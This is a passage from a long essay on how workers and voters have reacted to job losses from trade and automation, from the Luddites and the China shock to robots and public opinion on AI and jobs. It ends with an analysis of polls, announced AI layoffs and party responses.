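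The size of the effects is uncertain. The margin of error for the effect on the chance of electing a Republican runs from almost nothing to about 23 percentage points, and several of the other estimates are only just statistically significant. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which is fair. They also cite James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that members of Congress from exposed districts voted for more protectionist trade bills whichever party held the seat. These votes link displacement to policy more directly than a change of party does, because Republican leaders in those years still favoured free trade.

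### Western Europe and the Brexit referendum

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig applied the same kind of measure to 76 elections in fifteen European countries between 1988 and 2007. Regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties and shifted to the right overall. According to a summary of the research reproduced by Naked Capitalism (2017), radical-right parties won 0.7 percentage points more of the vote in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. These parties averaged 5 per cent of the vote, so the difference is about a seventh of their average support.

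Many of these parties combined free markets at home with protection from foreign competition, a combination Stanig and Colantone call economic nationalism. It may appeal even to workers who would gain from a larger welfare state, because tariffs are meant to prevent factory closures rather than compensate people afterwards.

The estimated effect on the Brexit referendum of June 2016 was larger. Colantone and Stanig compared 167 British regions, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrumental variable. According to their summary for VoxEU, an increase of one standard deviation in import exposure added two percentage points to the Leave vote. They also compare two Welsh regions: the Gwent Valleys, among the most exposed in Britain, and Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan, among the least. The estimate predicts a gap of four and a half points in Leave support, but the actual gap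 was 16, so by this estimate imports explain a little over a quarter of it.

People reacted even if they had not lost a job. Among 31,409 respondents to the British Election Study, the effect was about as strong for service workers, whose jobs Chinese factories did not threaten, as for everyone else. Voters apparently responded to the state of their region. A countermovement can therefore draw on many more people than the market displaces, which makes it stronger but ties the remedy less closely to the injury.

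Leave voters often gave immigration as their reason. Yet regions with more foreign-born residents were, if anything, less likely to vote Leave, and people in regions exposed to Chinese imports held more negative views of immigrants regardless of local immigration levels. Colantone and Stanig conclude that immigration was a scapegoat for economic decline. The published article, Colantone and Stanig (2018), *Global Competition and Brexit*, qualifies this conclusion by reporting that regions with more immigrants from countries that had recently joined the European Union did vote more for Leave. Immigration may therefore have had some effect of its own, even if trade made people more willing to blame it.

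### Thin compensation

In 1962, partly to win support for lower tariffs, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers had to petition the government and show that imports had contributed to their layoffs. Those who qualified could get retraining and a longer period of income support.

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people whom Chinese imports hurt. In a 2013 study, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments in an area by about $58 per resident. The programme supplied about 23 cents of this. Medical benefits, pensions and disability payments supplied most of the rest. Most of the compensation for the China shock therefore came from programmes that Congress had designed for the old and the sick. Disability pensions also give people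 a reason to stay out of work.

Some evidence indicates that a larger programme would have done more. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones, and found that workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that voters punished presidents more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller where the government had accepted more of the affected workers into the programme. Those places may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions to file petitions, so Margalit's result is only suggestive. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and officials stopped accepting new groups of workers.

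### Tariffs that brought votes but few jobs

In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21.0 per cent, and China raised its tariffs on American goods from 8.0 to 21.8 per cent. The administration restricted imports to protect manufacturers, and it paid farmers more than $23 billion to compensate them for the sales they lost to retaliation.

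Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, followed 722 local labour markets through 2023. They measured the share of each area's jobs in industries that American tariffs protected, and the share in industries that foreign governments targeted with retaliatory tariffs. In the average area, the import tariffs raised the share of working-age people with a job by about 0.07 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.2. The tariffs might therefore have had no effect, and a large effect is unlikely. Manufacturing jobs showed no gain. Retaliation reduced employment in 2018 and 2019, especially in crop farming and transport, but these losses later faded.

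Imports from the targeted countries fell and protected firms sold more, but at least half of the increase in sales came from higher prices. The trade restriction gave these firms money and a reason to expand. They used part of the money to buy machinery, and their spending on it rose considerably more than their payrolls. Local incomes rose briefly, and about two-thirds of the gain went to owners of businesses or other capital.

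The farm payments did better on this measure. Areas that received more of them had more jobs, and the effect lasted through 2023. Their average effect across the country was tiny, since most areas received very little. The government also targeted them poorly. North Dakota and Montana received large payments per person, although retaliation had not hit either state particularly hard.

The political effects were much clearer. Autor, Beck and colleagues estimate that the import tariffs added 0.81 points to Trump's share of the two-party vote across the 2020 and 2024 elections, while retaliation took away only 0.07. Allowing for the swing towards him in industrial areas in 2016 hardly changes the estimate. By this estimate, without the trade war he would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes, but he would still have become president.

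Voters rewarded the tariffs even though they had gained little from them. Residents of protected areas were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen, so they do not seem to have believed that the tariffs made them better off. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 per cent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 per cent agreed that American consumers were paying for them, and 86 per cent thought it necessary to confront China over trade. Autor, Beck and colleagues conclude that voters valued the confrontation itself.

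As further evidence, they point to the areas that Chinese imports had hurt most before 2007. The trade war added an estimated 1.07 points to the Republican vote there, compared with 0.46 elsewhere. But these areas had about 2.3 times as much tariff protection, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two gains. The figures therefore show that the tariffs favoured places that imports had already damaged, but not that voters there were more grateful for a given amount of protection.

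The poll is better evidence for the symbolic explanation, which matters for any theory of countermovements. Polanyi assumed that people demand protection because they need it. But if voters reward a restriction that doesn't protect them, politicians can keep supplying it, so the fact that a protective law survives doesn't prove that it protects anyone.

### Open economies with large governments

In 1998, Dani Rodrik found a very different response to trade. Across more than a hundred countries, those that traded more also had larger governments. The relationship was strongest where export and import prices were most volatile, which suggested that governments spent more to insure people against shocks from abroad. On this account, governments compensate people more as trade grows, as Polanyi's double movement would predict, and tariffs are unnecessary.

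Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg objected in the same year that small countries trade more and have larger governments for separate reasons. Small countries have to trade because they can't make everything themselves. Their governments take a larger share of the economy because the cost of courts, ministries and roads is spread over fewer people. This weakens the claim that trade caused the spending, but it doesn't explain Rodrik's finding on volatile prices.

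Even if Rodrik was right, the relationship describes how countries differed after decades of building their institutions. It doesn't predict what a government will do in the ten years after a sudden shock. The United States entered the China shock with comparatively weak insurance for displaced workers and did little to strengthen it. *The Backlash of Globalization* (Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig, 2021) finds that electorates, legislatures and governments in 23 rich democracies have moved in a protectionist direction since the mid-1990s, so the shift was not only American.

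Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, blame the rise of economic nationalism on the failure to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks. They may be right, but their regional comparisons do not test whether addressing those effects would have prevented it. Western Europe had far larger welfare states than the United States, and the radical right gained there too. Perhaps the benefits were still too small, or money doesn't make up for losing a town's main employer. Margalit's American results favour more compensation, but the European elections suggest limits to what it can prevent.

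### Robots and the radical right

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does factory work such as welding, painting or moving parts. Economists measure an area's exposure to robots much as they measure its exposure to imports. They weight the growth in robots per thousand workers in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

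Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen asked in 2018 whether these losses had affected the 2016 election. They found that support for Trump was higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after allowing for imports and offshoring. They calculated that if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have become president.

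Autor and colleagues similarly estimate that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese import growth had been half as large. Both estimates can be correct, because Trump won these states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost any influence could have decided the result. For the same reason, neither shows that its cause had a large effect. The effect of robots is also difficult to separate from that of other troubles. Carmakers installed more robots than any other American industry, but car-making towns had also faced Mexican competition and the bankruptcy of General Motors.

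A robot can enrich an engineer and displace a welder in the same town, so a regional average may hide the effect on both. In 2021, Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig tried to avoid this problem by studying individuals in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not rely on people's current jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a van. Instead, they used characteristics such as age and education to predict which occupation each person would probably have had before robots spread. They then combined this prediction with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots.

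People with higher exposure on this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and exposure to trade. The method predicts people's occupations only roughly, but it is a real improvement because it lets researchers include people who have already left the threatened job. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) lists several other studies that link automation risk to radical-right support. However, these voters may not have been voting against robots, since the parties they chose emphasized immigration far more.

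### What people ask for when a machine takes the job

Nicole Wu calls this pattern "misattributed blame". In a large American survey from 2016, Wu found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. They may have been blaming the wrong cause, but many routine factory jobs can go either to a robot or to a cheaper worker abroad, so some of them had good reason to worry about trade. Researchers can't separate misplaced blame from justified worry with a survey of attitudes, but they can with an experiment, because they decide what caused the job loss.

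In *Labor Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik asked Americans online about an imaginary factory that was going to lay off workers. They randomly varied the reason given for the layoffs, which could be new technology, a fall in demand, bad management or a move of production abroad. Participants could favour no government action, financial help for the workers or restrictions on imports.

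In the experiment, layoffs of every kind made people want the government to do more, mostly through trade protection. The demand for protection was strongest when production moved to a developing country. Support for financial help rose only when bad management caused the layoffs, perhaps because people then saw the workers as victims of someone who ought to pay. Clinton supporters who read about a trade shock became as protectionist as Trump supporters normally were. What people blamed for the layoffs therefore affected what they asked for, and a short text could change it. Since limits on technology were not among the choices, the experiment can't show whether people would have wanted them.

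Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* tested whether better information would redirect the blame. In three survey experiments, Zhang told American workers how automation had affected jobs and might affect them in future. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

These results conflict in part. Di Tella and Rodrik found that news of layoffs increased demand for government action, while Zhang found that news of automation changed no policy preferences. The stories may explain the difference, since Di Tella and Rodrik described particular workers at a particular factory, and a threat to jobs in general is easier to ignore. Neither experiment reproduces the experience of living for years in a town whose factory has closed, which is what the voting studies pick up. A few minutes of reading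 may not be enough to change opinions about welfare or immigration that people have held for most of their lives.

Findings on compensation also differ. Chueri and Törnberg cite research in which workers at risk of automation tended to support benefits for people who lose their jobs, though not necessarily spending on training. Aina Gallego and colleagues found little sign of this in a 2022 survey in Spain or in an experiment within it. Most Spanish workers thought new technology had improved their workplaces. The minority who worried about it wanted the government to slow technological change, but did not especially want more compensation or redistribution.

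The Spanish result is the clearest evidence in this group that people will ask for limits on machines. It may reflect a difference between countries, since Spain has stronger job protection than the United States. It may also reflect the survey questions, since Gallego and colleagues asked about slowing technology down, whereas the only restriction Di Tella and Rodrik offered was on imports. Voters have usually had the same narrow choice in elections. In 2016, an American worker who blamed robots could vote for a tariff or a border wall, but neither major candidate proposed limiting robots.

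## What the past cases share in timing, coalitions and policy

Similar kinds of coalition secured the protective laws that governments enforced, but the delays varied widely. The table compares six disruptions known for their riots or laws with six in which workers won little or settled by contract.

| Disruption | Start | First unrest | First law | First enforced law or main measure | Coalition | Policy form | Effect on the technology or trade |
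|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth-finishing machines, England | By 1802 | 1811–12 | None; Parliament repealed old bans in 1809 | Troops and the death penalty, 1812 | Croppers, few allies | Repression | Machines spread |
| Threshing machines, England | 1786; wider use after 1810 | 1830 | None | Poor Law of 1834, which cut relief | Labourers, some farmers | Repression | Perhaps a slower return |
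| Cotton mills, Britain | 1771 | 1779 | 1802 | Act of 1833, enforced from 1835 | Workers, Tories, clergy, some mill owners | Restriction of hours | Industry kept growing |
| Grain imports, Germany and France | About 1870 | Lobbying, 1870s | 1879; 1885 | Higher duties, 1887; 1894 | Landowners, farmers, manufacturers | Restriction | Dearer grain at home |
| Economic crisis, United States | 1929 | 1930 | 1932 | Wagner Act, upheld in 1937 | Unions, liberal and southern Democrats | Restriction of terms of work, some compensation | No lasting limit on machines |
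| Chinese imports, United States | 2001 | Votes, by 2010 | Tyre tariff, 2009 | Tariffs of 2018 | Republicans, protected industries | Restriction, payments to farmers | Fewer Chinese imports, few new jobs |
| Power looms, Britain | 1785; wider use by the 1820s | 1812 | None | Wage bill failed, 1835 | Weavers, a few MPs | None | Looms replaced hand weavers |
| Dial telephones, United States | 1889; wider use after 1919 | Strikes over pay and union rights, 1919 and 1923 | None | None | Operators' union | None | Complete by 1978 |
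| Recorded sound, United States | 1927 | 1929 | None | Royalty fund, 1944 | Musicians' union | Compensation by contract | Recording resumed |
| Cargo machinery, US West Coast | 1950s | Local resistance, 1950s | None | Agreement of 1960 | Dockworkers and employers | Compensation and enablement by contract | Far less labour per ship |
| Automation scare, United States | 1950s | Little | 1962 | Training programmes, 1962 | President and Congress | Compensation | None |
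| Office computers, United States | 1950s | Health complaints, 1980s | Local law, 1988 | None; a court struck the law down | Office workers' groups | Local restriction | None |

### How the starting date changes the lag

The Swing riots of 1830 came 44 years after the threshing machine was invented, 20 years after it began to spread and one year after a failed harvest. No protective law followed, so the legislative lag can't be measured. Farm workers got a legal minimum wage in 1917, but Parliament introduced it to secure food in wartime, so it hardly counts as a response to threshing machines.

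Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. The first Factory Act passed 31 years later, in 1802, and inspectors began enforcing a limit on working hours in 1835, 64 years after the mill opened. But mills multiplied only after Arkwright lost his patents in 1785, and the lags from that date are 17 and 50 years. Enforcement began just five years after 1830, when Oastler started writing about "Yorkshire slavery".

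The crash of October 1929 seems to be a firmer starting date, but the lag still depends on which law counts as the first protective one. Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act, which stopped federal courts from banning most strikes, two years and five months after the crash, in March 1932. The Recovery Act came less than four years after the crash, and the Wagner Act became enforceable after seven and a half. If the real disruption was mass production, which Ford's moving assembly line introduced in 1913, the Recovery Act took 20 years and an enforceable Wagner Act about 24.

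Trump's main tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018, sixteen and a half years after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. President Barack Obama had already put a tariff on Chinese tyres in 2009, less than eight years after China joined. If we count from 1991, when Chinese imports were already growing, the lag is 18 years to the tyre tariff and 27 to the main ones. One form of compensation, Trade Adjustment Assistance, came before the disruption and was 39 years old when China joined.

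A forecaster who chooses the start date afterwards can say that the same Factory Act took five years or 64. A fairer start date is when firms begin to use a technology, or buy an import, on a large scale, since few people lose work before then. Measured this way, enforced protection took 50 years for the cotton mills, about nine for German grain and 16.5 for the main tariffs on China, which is too wide a range to be much use in a forecast.

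The delay between passing a law and enforcing it is easier to explain. Enforcement in the mills took 33 years because Parliament first had to create factory inspectors. Enforcement of the Wagner Act took almost two years, until the Supreme Court upheld it. Tariffs took effect almost at once because governments already had customs officers. A restriction that an existing agency can enforce should therefore take effect sooner than one that needs a new agency.

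### Correcting for the choice of cases

The lags cover only disruptions that led to a law, so an average of them would leave out the workers who never got one. Nine of the table's rows concern new technology, and in six of those the workers got no protective law. The median wait across the nine therefore can't be given in years.

Even this count, in which three of nine technologies led to a protective law, is probably too high, because trades that didn't mount much of a countermovement left historians little to study. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes the musicians' leader James Petrillo on two such trades, the iceman and the coachman, who lost their work to the refrigerator and the car. Twelve more trades like these would lower the share to three in 21.

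Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a disruption leads to protection, but comparing them can suggest why some reactions were stronger. Doctors similarly learn about the causes of a disease by comparing patients with healthy people, although this can't tell them how common the disease is. That method requires a fair sample of healthy people. The weak reactions used for comparison here may not be a fair sample, because historians know only about the ones that left good records.

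### Reactions that won little

Handloom weavers failed to win wage regulation even though they were numerous, their trade declined slowly and they had an ally in Parliament. The number of people weaving cotton by hand in Britain fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 in 1850. Weavers had petitioned for a minimum wage since before the Luddite attacks. In 1835 John Fielden, the mill owner behind the Ten Hours Act, supported a bill to regulate their pay, but it failed. A royal commission whose members included Nassau Senior, an opponent of the ten-hour day, then advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

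American telephone operators are the best-documented weak case. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard until dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switching to 1889. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, first installed dial telephones in 1919 and did not finish until 1978. The paper attributes the delay mainly to the company's own circumstances. AT&T's billing, prices and equipment had all developed around the operators and had to be changed together, and the machines paid for themselves only in larger markets.

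When a town did switch to dial telephones, operators lost their jobs quickly. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares more than 2,800 towns and cities between 1910 and 1940 and finds that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a switch. By comparison, Caprettini and Voth report that winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher in parishes with threshing machines than elsewhere. They also describe the loss of operators' jobs as gradual, which is true of the country as a whole but not of a single town, where the switch itself took a few minutes.

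Towns switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. The telephone industry's total number of operators still rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, so there was no national collapse in operator jobs to protest against.

Many operators also left voluntarily. AT&T's internal memos put turnover at up to 40 per cent a year, and an exchange usually needed two or three years to prepare for the switch to dialling. At that rate, a company that hired no replacements would lose 64 per cent of its operators in two years and 78 per cent in three. AT&T expected dialling to replace up to 80 per cent of operators in large cities. But it had to staff the switchboards until the last night, and the women who had made a career of the job were the least likely to have left by then.

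Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, including those who had changed their names on marriage. Operators in towns that switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those still at work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. These women lost the most, but they were a small and ageing group. Younger women entering the labour market found jobs as secretaries, typists and waitresses instead, and their employment rate did not fall, so they had little reason to object.

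The operators had organised too, and in 1919 they shut down New England's telephones and won higher pay and the right to a union. According to Simons (1923), in *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine*, they struck again in 1923 and lost, while the company was already installing automatic telephones. AT&T's engineers had recommended mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, which doesn't fit well with the claim by the local history site Mass Moments that the 1919 strike made the company decide to depend less on operators. Feigenbaum and Gross find that towns with unionised operators were more likely to adopt mechanical switching by 1940, but the size of the town mattered far more, and past strikes made no clear difference.

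Fear of automation in general produced even less restriction. American unemployment reached about 7 per cent in 1961, and President John F. Kennedy called automation a major challenge of the decade. Congress paid for retraining in 1962 and set up a national commission on automation in 1964. In 1966 the commission proposed a guaranteed minimum income and half a million public jobs, but Congress adopted neither. No single displaced trade was behind the scare, and by then a boom had cut unemployment below 4 per cent and removed the urgency.

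Office computers then changed the work of millions of clerks and typists without any comparable alarm. Employers had to reorganise work around the machines, as AT&T had done with dialling, and this spread the losses over decades. Feigenbaum and Gross note, for example, that the US Internal Revenue Service had to make changes across the whole agency when it computerised tax returns. When office workers campaigned in the 1980s, they did so largely over eye strain and other health complaints. Suffolk County, New York, passed a law on computer screens in 1988, and a court struck it down the following year.

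### Two bargains over machines

American musicians fought recorded sound twice, with opposite results. The first fight began in the late 1920s, when films with soundtracks replaced the orchestras that had accompanied silent films. According to Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), sound films created about 200 studio jobs, while some 4,000 cinemas had once employed musicians. The American Federation of Musicians refused to stop its members from recording and appealed to the public instead. It bought space in 798 newspapers and collected more than three million coupons from people who opposed "canned music". The campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years and saved few jobs. In 1931 the union's president admitted that a strike could not close a single theatre.

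Petrillo, who became president in 1940, chose a target that still needed musicians. On 1 August 1942 the union banned its members from making records. In a Gallup poll, 73 per cent of the public favoured legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 per cent opposed it. The government sought an injunction and lost, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act protected labour disputes from such orders. Petrillo then defied the National War Labor Board and turned down a request from President Roosevelt.

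The employers gave way one at a time. DownBeat (2024) explains that Decca settled in September 1943 because it sold only records, while RCA Victor and Columbia could wait because they belonged to broadcasting companies that were doing well. Those two signed in November 1944. The contracts required the companies to pay fees into a union fund, starting at a quarter of a cent per record, Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported. The musicians then went back to making records, with no limit on how many.

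Mars, a lawyer writing in the magazine of the union's New York branch, calls the strike "an overwhelming success". Petrillo's fund collected about $4.5 million, or about $100 for each of the 45,000 musicians it paid, mostly to play free public concerts. Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) objects that the money went to the fund instead of to the musicians who had made the records and lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban. Mars also thinks the ban hurt the big bands, because singers could keep recording without them.

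Public hostility later hurt the union, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made its sole control of the fund illegal. After a second ban in 1948, the two sides set up a jointly run fund that still pays for free concerts.

Before machines had taken most of their work, West Coast dockworkers agreed to accept mechanization in exchange for money. Their union had long enforced rules on the size of loads and work gangs. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, its leaders concluded that they could not resist new methods indefinitely, and their members wanted pensions and health benefits. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could introduce labour-saving machinery and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already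 set aside.

The payments came to $29 million. FoundSF puts the industry's savings over the same contract at about $200 million, so the fund cost employers roughly a seventh of what they gained, not counting higher wages. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only against work lost to the new methods, not to slack trade. The agreement also penalised unofficial strikes by cutting the employers' payments for each day lost.

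Shipping containers later reduced the labour needed for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In July 1971 some 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, largely over who should pack and unpack the containers. The strike closed the ports for 134 days in all, with a break under a court injunction. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1974) in *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, fully registered men won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, and employers agreed to a tax of a dollar a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. The pay guarantee survived, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months.

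### What separated strong reactions from weak ones

Parishes near manufacturing towns were calmer, which suggests that unrest depended heavily on whether people could find other work. But the new jobs have to suit the people who lost the old ones. Feigenbaum and Gross found signs that, a century later, young women had more trouble finding alternatives to telephone operators' jobs in manufacturing towns, the kind of place that had offered farm labourers other work. The Depression also made alternatives harder to find.

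Concentrated losses made people angrier but did not win them protection. When the croppers in one part of Yorkshire lost a well-paid craft within a few years, the government sent soldiers against them. It did appoint inspectors to protect children working in mills, although they were scattered across several counties.

The musicians' case is the best evidence that strike power matters, because the same union fought the same kind of machine twice. It lost to the cinemas, which could use soundtracks and do without musicians altogether, but won against the record companies, which needed musicians for every new record. It won even though the public, which had sympathized with it in the first fight, was angry with it in the second. The comparison is imperfect because the union had recovered from the Depression by 1942, and a wartime shortage of shellac was already limiting record production, which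 if anything made the ban easier for the companies to bear.

Votes seem to matter less than one might expect. Mill children won protection before most workers could vote. American women could vote throughout the years when automation replaced them as telephone operators, but no party took up their cause. Votes probably count most when the people harmed live in places that decide elections, as factory workers in Michigan and Pennsylvania did in 2016.

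Every national restriction that governments enforced had allies with motives of their own. In Fielden's two campaigns, a limit on factory hours also suited the aims of clergy and Tories, whereas a minimum wage for handloom weavers offered little to anyone else. But any law that passes must have had supporters in office, so this pattern helps forecasters only if they can identify the allies beforehand.

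Slumps helped campaigns succeed in 1933 and probably in 1847, but weavers and theatre musicians also went through slumps and their campaigns failed. A slump isn't necessary either, at least for restrictions on trade, since Trump raised tariffs in 2018 with unemployment near 4 per cent. Judging by the 1960s, a boom can end a campaign that has no organised trade behind it.

Having a visible target made surprisingly little difference to the outcome. Every household with a dial telephone could see what had replaced the operator. Tractors were also easy to see, and horse breeders and dealers paid for a large campaign against them. The online post *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* reports that the Horse Association of America raised $100,000 by 1920 and handed out a million publications a year. Farmers bought tractors anyway. Having a machine to break or boycott may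 explain the tactics protesters used in 1811 and 1830 better than it explains any law.

Policy seems to have depended on whom a restriction would hurt. Tariffs first hurt foreign producers, who can't vote, while limits on machines hurt domestic employers, who can lobby and threaten to close. Of the nine technologies in the table, only the cotton mill led to a national restriction that a government enforced, and that law limited working hours rather than machines. The musicians and dockworkers accepted payments and allowed the machines.

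These comparisons are not a statistical test. Six yes-or-no conditions (concentrated losses, other jobs, strike power or votes, allies, a slump and a visible target) can combine in 64 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. The comparisons between the musicians' two fights and between parishes near and far from towns are stronger evidence than the rest of the table, because much else was the same within each pair.

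### Predictions that could fail

These predictions apply to a rich democracy in which firms have begun to use a new labour-saving technology on a large scale.

1. For at least five years, no national government will enforce a limit on how much of the technology firms may install or how many workers it may replace. Laws on pay, hours, safety or notice of layoffs will come first. One enforced national cap or moratorium within that time would refute this.
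2. The first restriction that actually stops someone from building or using the technology will come through a body that already exists, such as a court, licensing board or planning authority. A new agency acting first would refute this.
3. Any national restriction that a government enforces will have the public support, before the vote, of an organised group whose own members are not losing work. A law that displaced workers won alone would refute this.
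4. The first contracts that limit the technology or pay workers to accept it will come from unions that existed before it spread and could stop production. They will protect current members better than new entrants. If workers without an established union got such a contract first, the prediction would fail.
5. Among equally exposed places, protest will be more common where unemployment is above the national average. No difference after five years, or a difference in the other direction, would refute this.
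6. In the first two national elections after the technology spreads, the party that gains most in exposed regions will campaign more on trade or immigration than on limits to the technology. It would be wrong if that party made such limits its main economic promise.

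## What voters and parties want done about AI and jobs

The political debate about AI and work has grown faster than the job losses. In 2026 most Americans said in polls that the government had done too little to regulate AI, although employers had blamed AI for the loss of fewer than one in a thousand jobs that year. In most parliaments, members who talked about AI and work mainly wanted to speed up AI adoption. A countermovement is supposed to start with displacement, so the case of AI shows how far fear of future job losses can substitute for actual ones.

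### How many jobs AI has taken

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, by the firm's count, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts through October 2026, around 20 per cent of the year's total. Only economic conditions, with 130,531, ranked higher. But the United States has roughly 160 million workers, so the cuts attributed to AI come to less than 0.1 per cent of jobs. They also varied greatly by month, with only 1,265 in October, about a tenth of the monthly average, so a few large announcements probably make up much of the total.

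The count could be too high or too low. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Kate Fortmueller, who researches film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for chief executives who want to please shareholders. But a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. AT&T could shed many of its telephone operators this way.

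Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded in November that AI had not yet caused a wave of layoffs. They expected a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market through 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years. They warned that the full effect might not appear until a recession. In past recessions, routine jobs disappeared quickly, especially after a productivity boom, and did not come back. If that happens again, people will lose work to AI when other jobs are hardest to find, and they may blame the recession rather than AI.

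Studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have mostly found no detectable effect on total employment or wages. Experts disagree about what comes next, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts them into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. The lack of a detectable effect so far is compatible with all three views.

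The companies that build AI have published some of the more alarming forecasts. In the most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, nearly one in five knowledge workers would be out of a job by 2030, and labour's share of national income would fall from 60 to 45 per cent. The In These Times article *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* points out that Anthropic released these scenarios two months before it sold shares to the public, and that its value to investors depends on how much paid work its software can do. This financial interest is a good reason to distrust the figures, but workers who read them still have good cause to worry.

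### Wide concern and little action

In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate it (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). In an NBC News poll cited by City Journal, 57 per cent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 per cent thought the opposite. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even when the pollsters warned that the United States might lose its lead over China.

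None of these questions was specifically about jobs, and a person who wants AI regulated may be thinking of fraud, child safety or weapons. A poll for Working Families Power, published by The New Republic, dealt more directly with jobs. It found that working-class Americans wanted a large retraining programme, funded partly by a tax on big companies that replace workers with AI. However, Working Families Power, which paid for the poll, campaigns on such issues.

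People can also hold a strong opinion about AI without basing their vote on it. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in Gallup's list of the issues Americans considered most important. City Journal cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI's importance to voters had risen faster than that of dozens of other issues, which is consistent with Gallup's result if very few voters considered AI important to begin with.

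In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why parties had mostly not taken up the issue. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among the 3,304 people in a control group who read no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

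The other participants read a statement by an invented politician. A pessimistic statement that promised to protect workers raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic statement that promised to promote the technology lowered it by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4.0. But the statements had little effect on which intervention participants favored. All three slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic and optimistic statements had clearly different effects on support for a tax on robots.

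Battiston and colleagues also offered people real petitions on Change.org. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only around 3 per cent did. Just over half of those who signed chose a balanced petition, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers, while 36 per cent chose the pessimistic one. This level of action is far from unrest, even if some survey respondents may simply not have bothered to follow a link.

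Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, which would explain why politicians avoid it. This conclusion is too broad, because a party that wanted to mobilise people against AI would use the pessimistic message.

### Retraining, regulation and immigration

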